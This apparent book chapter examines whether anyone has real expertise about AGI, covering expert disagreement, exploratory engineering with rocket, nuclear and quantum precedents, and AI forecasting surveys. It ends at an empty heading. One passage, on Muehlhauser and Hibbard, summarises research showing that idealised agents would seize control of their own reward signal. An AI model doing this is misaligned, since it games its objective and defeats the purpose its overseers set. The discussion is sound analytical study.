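### Karnofsky's missing field

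In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. In *AI Timelines*, he asked why there was no expert consensus on such claims and answered that the topics "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". No job or qualification covers everything they require: some neuroscience to compare a model with an animal's brain, curve-fitting to estimate the cost of training, and economic history to judge whether the economy could suddenly grow much faster.

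Karnofsky rejected leaving forecasts of transformative AI to AI researchers. He compared it to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they have some of the relevant knowledge, but building something is a different activity from forecasting its future. He also doubted that this forecasting would fit naturally into a university, because it seemed to him more like predicting who will win the next election than like political science, which studies how voters and governments interact.

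Karnofsky also gave the sceptic's case, much of which he had felt himself. To the sceptic, the claim that AI could make this the most important century in history is wild and sounds like self-delusion, and most people can't trust themselves to assess the arguments. The few people who discuss them are similar to one another and rather cut off, so the whole thing may be a story that clever people tell themselves and support with charts. The sceptic therefore prefers to wait for a mature field, in which hundreds or thousands of experts criticise one another and reach a consensus like the one on climate change.

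Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was too small and insular, but he didn't think people should wait to act. If greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and climate science did not exist, spending decades building the science before cutting emissions would be a bad idea. He also argued that taking a claim seriously is the best way to attract someone who can refute it, and that a person who ignores every claim that lacks a consensus will never be among the first to act on anything important.

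The argument about time partly assumes what the sceptic doubts, because waiting is dangerous only if transformative AI might come soon. Karnofsky needs only a modest chance of that, and he put it at more than 10% by 2036, but his estimate drew heavily on work by the small group the sceptic distrusts. The argument about acting early also doesn't help people choose among the many alarming claims that lack a consensus. Karnofsky advises investigating a claim as far as is practical, and not dismissing it if the lack of consensus is the only objection left. That is reasonable for a foundation with a research staff, but a busy voter who followed this advice would be unable to dismiss many bad arguments, because they wouldn't find the flaws.

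In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco found the forecasts in Karnofsky's essay reasonable given his sources, and thought the experts who had reviewed those sources were credible. But they also thought his definition of transformative AI was too loose to check properly, and noted that six of his nine main sources came from his own organisation. The reviewers of one report on AI timelines included university economists and philosophers, while at least two of the seven reviewers of another worked on AI safety. So the discussion was less closed than the sceptic feared, but not fully independent.

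The field is larger in 2026. Research groups founded since Karnofsky's essay include Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power and money that go into AI models, and METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. But the experts have not reached the consensus that the sceptic wanted. Mint's *Future of AI* (2026) describes two camps of leading figures who disagree about whether AGI is close. It compares them to physicists, who disagreed about dark matter and the Big Bang in a recent survey of about 1,600 of them. Physicists still count as experts because they agree on an enormous amount of other physics. AI researchers agree on a good deal about how present systems work, but not on what would count as AGI. Forecasting and measuring AI is becoming a field, but AGI is not yet one in the sceptic's sense. Collins and Evans would not expect a consensus soon, since they think disputes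 in historical sciences are rarely settled.

### How can a layperson choose between experts?

A person who has to decide now must choose which experts to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how others rate their competence, their interests, and their track records.

The disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun is a good test case for expertise on AGI. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun held that current language models are not intelligent. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) quotes LeCun's view that, "except for a few domains", these models "are mostly information retrieval systems". LeCun also says they lack the world models that human-level reasoning requires. He accepts that machines will surpass people at some point, so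 he and Hassabis differ mainly about how and when.

A layperson can't check most of the premises in this dispute. Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. But a practised speaker can sound better informed than she is, and telling a real answer from a clever evasion takes some expertise too.

Ordinary people can check some claims, though. AI systems have now proved theorems nobody had proved before, so they cannot have retrieved the proofs. LeCun allowed for exceptions, and mathematics may be one of them, but his description fits the models of late 2026 less well than it fit those of February. This doesn't show that Hassabis is right about the five years.

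Public demonstrations can mislead people who don't know how they were set up. Collins and Evans describe how Britain's electricity board crashed a speeding train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel in a televised demonstration in 1984. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would never be convinced. Other experts noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact that could have pierced the flask, and that its wagon had no wheels that could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Similarly, someone who heard only GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 would not know how much the score depended on the harness.

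Counting experts is less useful than it seems, because they may have copied one another. Suppose a layperson thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. An expert, X, accepts such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false. X's support doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. An equally reliable expert, Y, who reached the same view independently would double the odds again, to give 80%. But if Y copies X nine times out of ten whether the claim is true or false, Y's support adds nothing and the probability stays at 67%. In general, Y's support multiplies the odds by

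P(Y accepts the claim, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts the claim, given that X does and it is false)

When this ratio is 1, Y is no help. Goldman concludes that a guru's thousand blind followers count for no more than the guru alone. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of people on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle doesn't always hold. One possible exception is when Y is good at choosing whom to follow, because Y's trust in X then gives a layperson who doesn't know how reliable X is some evidence in X's favour.

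Mint groups LeCun with Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, who think AGI is still far off, and lists Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman among those who expect it within a couple of years. A four-to-three count doesn't show which side is right, and the four are not fully independent. Amodei used to work at Altman's company, OpenAI, and three of the four run AI businesses that follow the same test results and compete for customers.

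A researcher's prizes and job title do not show which camp they belong to. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, yet they disagree about AGI. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. These honours are excellent evidence that all three know how to build AI systems, but they were not awarded for forecasting.

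Financial interests are easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap could be innocent, for instance if companies paid mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. But the gap is large enough to make a reader cautious about what AI companies say about their own products. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all run organisations that benefit when investors and customers expect AGI soon.

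Their critics have interests too. LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models and would have less to offer if language models turned out to be enough. Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that the field is on the wrong track (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*), and being wrong now would embarrass him. Such interests can distort a sincere opinion. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Amodei "deluded", which is an accusation of honest error. Amodei could say the same of LeCun, and a layperson would learn nothing from either remark.

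Both sides have something to gain, so it is more useful to look for statements that go against a speaker's interests. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that current models still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. LeCun, whose company is betting against language models, calls them "incredibly useful". A layperson has good reason to believe both statements, though mathematical results in the following months made Vinyals's claim about breakthroughs out of date.

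Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A layperson who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, even without understanding how the predictions were made. But the predictions have to be about the right subject. LeCun and Hinton both backed neural networks when most researchers had given up on them, which shows good judgment about methods but doesn't show that they can predict when AGI will arrive.

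Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, but experts can make predictions about AI that ordinary people can check much sooner. Marcus and Miles Brundage did this with their bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. People who can't follow either man's reasoning will still be able to see whether an AI has written a prize-worthy novel.

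## Have people known true things about machines before they existed?

People have sometimes worked out correctly what a machine could do before it existed, even though they couldn't practise on it. The American engineer Eric Drexler named this kind of work *exploratory engineering* and set out rules for doing it well. If some claims about AGI meet those rules, people could have expert knowledge on some questions about AGI before it exists.

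### Drexler's rules

Drexler is best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build things by putting molecules in place one at a time. He needed a way to study these machines before any existed. In an essay quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares his method, exploratory engineering, to the rough design work at the start of an ordinary project. Unlike an ordinary engineer, who goes on to build the product, an exploratory engineer only wants to learn what a future technology could do.

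Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes some of the rules from Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Drexler rejects any device that would break an established law, such as a perpetual motion machine, or that needs materials stronger than those in accepted physical models. His aim is "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". For example, an engineer might calculate that a bridge of ordinary steel could span at least a kilometre, though better steels might allow a longer span.

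Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, adds that the designs should be simple and have wide safety margins, so that they would still work if some of the numbers were wrong. He also insists that the results concern what *can* happen, not what *will*. Long-range weather forecasting does not qualify because scientists had no proven theory of it, and predicting that someone will find a theory is a different task from applying one.

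### Turing's computers

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other, as long as its tape contained the other machine's rules. General-purpose computers work on this principle, and engineers built the first electronic ones in the 1940s.

Turing also proved that there are things no such machine can do. The best-known version of the argument starts from the assumption that a program, H, can always determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite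 of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption, so H cannot exist.

This argument does not depend on what the computer is made of or how fast it runs, so it applies equally to a paper-tape machine and a modern data centre. Turing's rules for the universal machine contained errors that later readers corrected, but the errors did not invalidate the proof. His theory also did not predict what computers would cost or what people would do with them.

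### The rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published his rocket equation in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite. A rocket speeds up by throwing mass backwards, and each kilogram it throws has more effect as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up these effects gives

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its propellant, and ln is the natural logarithm.

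Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, m₀/m₁ has to be about 23, so a 1,000-tonne rocket can have only 44 tonnes left when its propellant runs out. If the tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, they come to 96 tonnes, and the rocket cannot reach orbit even without cargo.

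A two-stage rocket can reach orbit. If each stage supplies half the speed, the first burns 791 tonnes of propellant, then drops its 79 tonnes of tanks and engines. The second burns 103 tonnes of propellant and has 10 tonnes of tanks and engines, leaving 17 tonnes of cargo in orbit. Anyone with the rocket equation and a fair idea of how much tanks weigh could have worked this out without seeing a rocket. Drexler says that early twentieth-century engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures well enough to be confident that multistage rockets would reach orbit, although nobody could build one yet.

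Tsiolkovsky's equation was right, but the exhaust speed he put into it was too high. He assumed about 5.7 kilometres per second for a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen, which would require nearly all the heat of burning to become motion. Real engines reach about 4.5. His figure made a single-stage rocket look much easier than it is, and he didn't propose rockets with several stages until the 1920s.

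### A bomb that an aeroplane could carry

By early 1940, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which could split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape for this to continue. The *critical mass* is the amount of material at which the neutrons produced just balance those lost. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the physicist Rudolf Peierls thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, and that even then the chain reaction would die out. His colleague Otto Frisch asked what would happen with pure uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium.

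Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, calculated that a neutron in pure uranium-235 would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that size would weigh about 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure for the critical mass as about 46 kilograms, which is about 77 times their estimate.

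Most of the error came from the *fission cross-section*, which measures how large a target each nucleus presents. Frisch and Peierls assumed a value of 10 barns, while *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the best current value as 1.2 barns. Neutrons travel further between hits when the targets are smaller, and the critical mass grows with the cube of that distance. This mistake alone would have made their answer nearly 580 times too small. Other mistakes partly cancelled it. For example, they ignored that neutrons can bounce off nuclei, which keeps the neutrons in the metal longer and gives them more chances to cause fission.

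Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of 77, but they were still right that an aeroplane could carry the bomb. The real critical mass is 46 kilograms, a sphere only about 17 centimetres across, and a bomber could lift even the complete Hiroshima bomb, which weighed over 4 tonnes. The same error would have made an estimate of production time badly wrong. They imagined a plant that separated 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, which would produce their critical mass in six days but the real one in about 15 months. They also thought that only thermal diffusion, which separates the two kinds of uranium using a difference in temperature, could produce enough, but the Manhattan Project relied mainly on other methods.

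One of their successes was partly luck. They estimated that a 4.7-kilogram sphere would explode with the energy of about 10,000 tons of TNT. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) finds that this estimate was within a factor of about two of the energy of both wartime bombs. But the sphere they described would not have exploded.

Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls their analysis "fundamentally sound", which is fair. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no direct experiments to go on, "since nobody has ever yet built a super bomb", but they knew which quantities mattered and how they fitted together. Other physicists could check the doubtful quantity, the cross-section, without a bomb. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed that an American measurement pointed to a much smaller value than theirs,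 and he and Frisch set out to measure it with a particle accelerator in Liverpool.

### Quantum error correction

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that such a computer could quickly find the prime factors of large numbers, which would break widely used codes. John Preskill recounts in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) that several eminent physicists doubted anyone could build one, because the slightest outside disturbance spoils a quantum state.

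Ordinary computers can guard against errors by keeping copies, but a theorem of quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. And measuring a qubit to see whether it is still correct disturbs it. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), Shor recalls that people saw such principles as obstacles to error correction.

Shor found a way around these obstacles in 1995. In a simplified version, three qubits together hold the information of one, in a combination of "all three are 0" and "all three are 1". The computer checks only whether neighbouring qubits agree, without finding out what they hold. If the first disagrees with the second, but the second agrees with the third, the first has probably flipped, so the computer flips it back without having copied or measured the original state. Shor's full code used nine qubits and, according to *Quantum Error Correction* (2019),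 could correct any error in any one of them.

The extra qubits make errors too. Within two and a half years of Shor's factoring algorithm, theorists had proved that error correction still wins if each part fails rarely enough. For an important family of codes,

p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p_L is the error rate of the protected qubit, p is the error rate of the physical parts, p_th is the threshold, and d, the code's *distance*, measures how much redundancy it has. If p is a tenth of the threshold, going from distance 3 to 5 cuts errors tenfold, and going from 5 to 7 cuts them tenfold again.

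A sceptical article from 2006, *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?*, called this mathematics "somewhat detached from the physical reality". Experiments have since borne out the mathematics. In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), a code of distance 5 had 2.14 times fewer errors than one of distance 3. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used 13, 37 and 73 qubits for distances 3, 5 and 7. Errors per million rounds fell from 550 to 38 and then to about 5, or roughly twelvefold per step. The figure for distance 7 is imprecise because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, but the errors fell much as the formula predicts.

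The early theorists were too pessimistic about the threshold. *Towards Robust Quantum Computation*, a dissertation from 2000, puts it at about one error in 10,000 operations. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives about 0.7% to 1.1% for the surface code, a widely used later design, which is roughly a hundred times higher. But the theory gave no date, and experimenters needed about three decades to catch up with it.

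### Confident denials

Other experts have been badly wrong about machines that did not exist yet. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, which was to fire charged particles at nuclei. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. But nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no charge, and in 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium. The first reactor ran nine years after Rutherford's speech.

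Lord Kelvin, one of the great physicists of the nineteenth century, was similarly wrong about heavier-than-air flight, as the Wright brothers showed in December 1903. The astronomer Simon Newcomb was wrong too, but he gave an argument. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so a machine big enough to carry people would be too heavy for its wings. The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can stay up by flying faster.

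*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), despite its title, warns against declaring a technology impossible. One working design is enough to show that a technology is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has imagined. Rutherford ruled out one way of releasing nuclear energy and concluded that there were no others.

Some claims about what machines cannot do are certain, though. Turing's theorem holds because its proof covers every possible program. The no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state, is also true, and the sceptics were wrong only in assuming that error correction needed copies.

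These famous cases are also not a fair sample. People remember the calculations that proved correct and the denials that proved embarrassing, but forget the careful designs that failed and the experts who correctly dismissed a perpetual motion machine. The successes show that people can know things about machines before they are built, but we can't use them to estimate how often such claims are right.

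### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler's own proposal has fared much worse than the rocket. In 2003 he debated it with Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, in letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control each atom, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers and would instead hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond by ordinary chemistry, as they do in enzymes.

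Smalley answered that the enzymes we know work in water, so they cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He thought that without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. Drexler said that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that designers could choose different molecules when one combination failed. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that the list of working combinations would be anything but "a very, very short list".

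The two men disagreed about what existing physics implied for reactions that hardly anyone had tried, and neither proposed new physics. Drexler compared his studies to those of spaceflight before Sputnik, but a rocket designer can get from Newton's laws to orbit in a few lines of arithmetic. Getting from quantum mechanics to a factory made of molecules takes a long chain of calculations, and chemists usually need experiments to check such calculations. Knowing the laws that govern a device is therefore not enough unless someone can also reliably work out what they imply for it.

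Phoenix argues that a scientist who cannot find a specific error in Drexler's work should say "I don't know" instead of calling it impossible. That is fair to Drexler, but a design can have no known errors because few people have looked hard enough for them.

Living cells are full of working molecular machines, so nobody doubts that some kind of nanotechnology is possible. But in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones points out that cells work on quite different principles from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *Nanotechnology* (1995, updated July 2026), observes that even people Drexler inspired have ended up with wetter, more chemical technology than he imagined. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether anyone could develop Drexler's kind of manufacturing, or when.

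Drexler did less well when he went beyond his own rules and gave a date. In the mid-1990s he forecast working assemblers by 2026. Robin Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, objects in *My Critique Of Drexler* that people can learn little about how fast they will develop the technology by working out the consequences of physical law. Hanson guessed that full nanotechnology was still one to three centuries away.

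### Muehlhauser and Hibbard's proposal

Engineers normally check an AI system by testing it or proving things about its program, and both require a system that already exists. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) propose using the mathematical structure of whole classes of future agents to predict how they would behave. They cite Turing, early rocket scientists and quantum computing theorists as precedents.

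Their main example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Because AIXI can't be computed, they exclude it from exploratory engineering and use finite variants, which assume that the environment contains a limited amount of information. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown that some agents of this kind would seize control of their own reward signal. Bill Hibbard then found that an agent would not do this if it knew something about its environment in advance and had a goal that referred to its internal model of the world instead of an external reward. If such an agent wanted a tidy room, it would gain nothing by feeding itself a picture of one, as long as its model still represented the room as messy.

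Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are stretching exploratory engineering "a bit beyond Drexler's original definition", and that their models may not lead to useful designs. They compare these models to the theoretical ones that Butler Lampson used in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem" of how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Security researchers could then work on the problem.

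The two methods differ by more than "a bit". Drexler's is meant to show that at least one design could do something, while Muehlhauser and Hibbard want to show that every agent of a certain kind *would* do something, which is closer to Turing's proofs about all programs. Such a result can be certain and still not apply to the machine someone eventually builds. All rockets obey the rocket equation, at least before accounting for gravity and air resistance, because momentum works the same way for all of them, but no law of nature makes an AGI maximise its expected reward.

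The finite variants may also break Drexler's rule about materials. An agent that planned by examining every possible sequence of 30 actions would have far too many to check, like a salesman comparing every route through 30 cities. Drexler would reject a spacecraft that needed an impossibly strong metal, and an agent that needs this much computing power is not much more feasible. Muehlhauser and Hibbard do mention a rough approximation of AIXI that can play Pac-Man, but they report that some experts doubt this approach will lead to human-level AI.

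The proposal is more convincing as a way to find problems than to predict what AGI will do. If an agent with vast computing power seizes its own reward signal, the cause is not a lack of intelligence, so making the agent smarter will not fix it. This is useful to know before anyone builds a weaker agent on the same principle.

### What could play the part of physics?

The most serious objection is that AI has no settled theory like the one Newton's laws provided for rockets. Frisch and Peierls had never seen an atomic bomb, but they knew how neutrons and nuclei behaved. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting from an AI system's design what it will be able to do or what it will try to do. By Szabo's standard, predicting how AGI will behave looks more like forecasting next year's weather than designing a rocket.

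*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of unbuilt system. If the system is of a known kind, such as the next generation of an existing machine, people can judge claims about it against earlier versions and mature theory. If it is unprecedented, experts dispute even the simplifying assumptions, and nobody can check the argument or its conclusion against experience. Barrett and colleagues consider superintelligence unprecedented. AGI is harder to classify. It could turn out to be a somewhat better language model, which would have many predecessors but still no mature theory, or something else entirely, which might have neither.

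A defender of Muehlhauser and Hibbard can reply that AGI will have to obey ordinary physics. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. An AGI with one half in London and the other in Sydney also could not send a message from one half to the other and get a reply in less than about a tenth of a second, because no signal travels faster than light.

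Computer science supplies more limits, and Szabo regards theoretical computer science as the first major academic form of exploratory engineering. No AGI that runs on a computer could be Turing's H, a program that correctly decides whether *every* program will stop. Complexity theory, which studies how many steps a problem takes, also has proven limits. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the number of steps needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially as the board gets larger. These results are at least as certain as the rocket equation, and they apply to any AGI that is a computer program, however it is developed.

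But these theorems set limits on perfection, and an AGI could be far more capable than people without coming near those limits. Chess programs beat the world champion on an ordinary board without playing perfectly. The theorems show that even a superintelligence couldn't do everything, but they don't help predict whether an AGI could run a company or would obey its owners.

The human brain supports a claim that fits Drexler's rules much better. If people count as generally intelligent, and brains work by physical processes, then physics allows a general intelligence that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. This claim sets a lower bound on what is possible, needs no new science, and gives no date. It is a good reason not to call AGI impossible. But the brain is to AGI roughly what the bird was to the aeroplane. People could see from birds that heavy things can fly, but not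 that the first successful aircraft would have propellers and fixed wings.

Most of what people want to know about AGI depends on its design, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard lack a reason to think that real systems will resemble their reward maximisers. Frisch and Peierls also lacked crucial knowledge, but they could say exactly which number was missing, and Chadwick knew how to measure it. Further work on AIXI cannot show how closely a real AGI would resemble it, because that requires studying the systems that engineers build.

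## How well have experts forecast AI?

Drexler's rules don't allow an exploratory engineer to predict *when* someone will build a machine. People still ask AI experts for dates, and the experts have been giving them since the 1950s, so we can now check their record.

### The wrong column

The best-known study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. It compared 62 "expert" and 33 "non-expert" predictions of when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. About a third of the experts' dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, compared with 39% of the non-experts'. The pattern also resembled that of 15 older predictions that had already failed. These results fitted Armstrong and Sotala's view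 that nobody gets good at a task without feedback.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, later noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had reached the prediction. One of these, "expert authority", seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or somebody else's appeal to experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding came from misreading the column. They had counted Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel as non-experts, and had put the futurist Ray Kurzweil in both groups because only some of his predictions had the label.

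Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts now look different, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers' forecasts are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table shows that experts disagree with other people, but not that the experts are more accurate.

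One of the original findings still holds despite the mistake. Predictions fifty years apart were common, and at most one of any such pair can be right. But the popular prediction of "about 20 years" looks better now than it did at the time, because a 2012 prediction of 15 to 25 years meant 2027–2037, which many forecasters now find reasonable.

### Surveys of AI researchers

People with striking opinions are more likely to publish them, so a collection of published predictions may not represent the field. A survey can reach researchers who would never volunteer a prediction, but it matters which researchers it reaches. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

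Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues instead survey everyone they can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. Their first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), got replies from 352 researchers, or 21% of those they contacted. The third, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), got 2,778 replies. They ran the fourth in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of those invited replied, and that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

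Survey respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which Grace and her colleagues call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They also estimate when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is called "full automation of labor". For both, respondents are told to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

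| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The researchers produce these dates by taking three points from each respondent, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. They fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

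Researchers' estimated date for HLMI moved one year earlier in the six years before the 2022 survey, then 13 years earlier in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. The question's wording had not changed, and inviting authors from more venues seemed to make little difference, so researchers had probably changed their minds. The date moved another five years earlier in 2024. Repeated shifts in one direction suggest that researchers may be adjusting too slowly, because if they could foresee that next year's models would lead them to choose an earlier date, they should have chosen it already.

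### Every task, but not every job?

In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by 2047. They gave the same chance of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later, although the two are nearly the same event. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and writing notes, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could apparently do the surgeon's job too.

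Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several explanations. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider four jobs and name another that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question on HLMI told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

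The survey's explicit instruction to exclude economic deployment is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment". They used language models to draft most of the text and people to check it, and neither caught the mistake.

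80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. The survey's wording also rules out that interpretation, at least if priests keep their jobs because they are human.

Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held similar beliefs. We therefore can't treat either date as simply what AI researchers believe about when machines will outdo people at everything. A minister might start planning after hearing only "2047" but leave it to a successor after hearing only "2116".

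The forecasts also depended on the format of the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, while others gave its chances of arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate. Both figures were below the 37 years in the previous survey's combined forecast, so the format can't explain why the date moved.

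Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because a bias from the wording should affect every survey similarly. But the changes are not entirely consistent. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved slightly earlier, while the date for full automation moved about 26 years later.

Forecasts about single tasks are easier to check, and several predicted progress far too late. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do this by 2024 at the latest. In 2023 they also badly misjudged which of two tasks AI would do first. They gave it a 50% chance of wiring a new house within 17 years, and of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. AI produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize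 problems, in about three years, while the models that Artificial Analysis tested still could not load a washing machine.

Grace herself writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends collecting them because governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and rough guesses from well-informed people are often better than decision-makers' unstated ones. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify treating the forecast of 2047 as a measurement.

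Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences and found that every forecast differed by conference. Those attending the conference on human-level AI expected the fastest progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff may know more about the newest systems, or they may have joined because they already expected such growth.

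### Specialists against superforecasters

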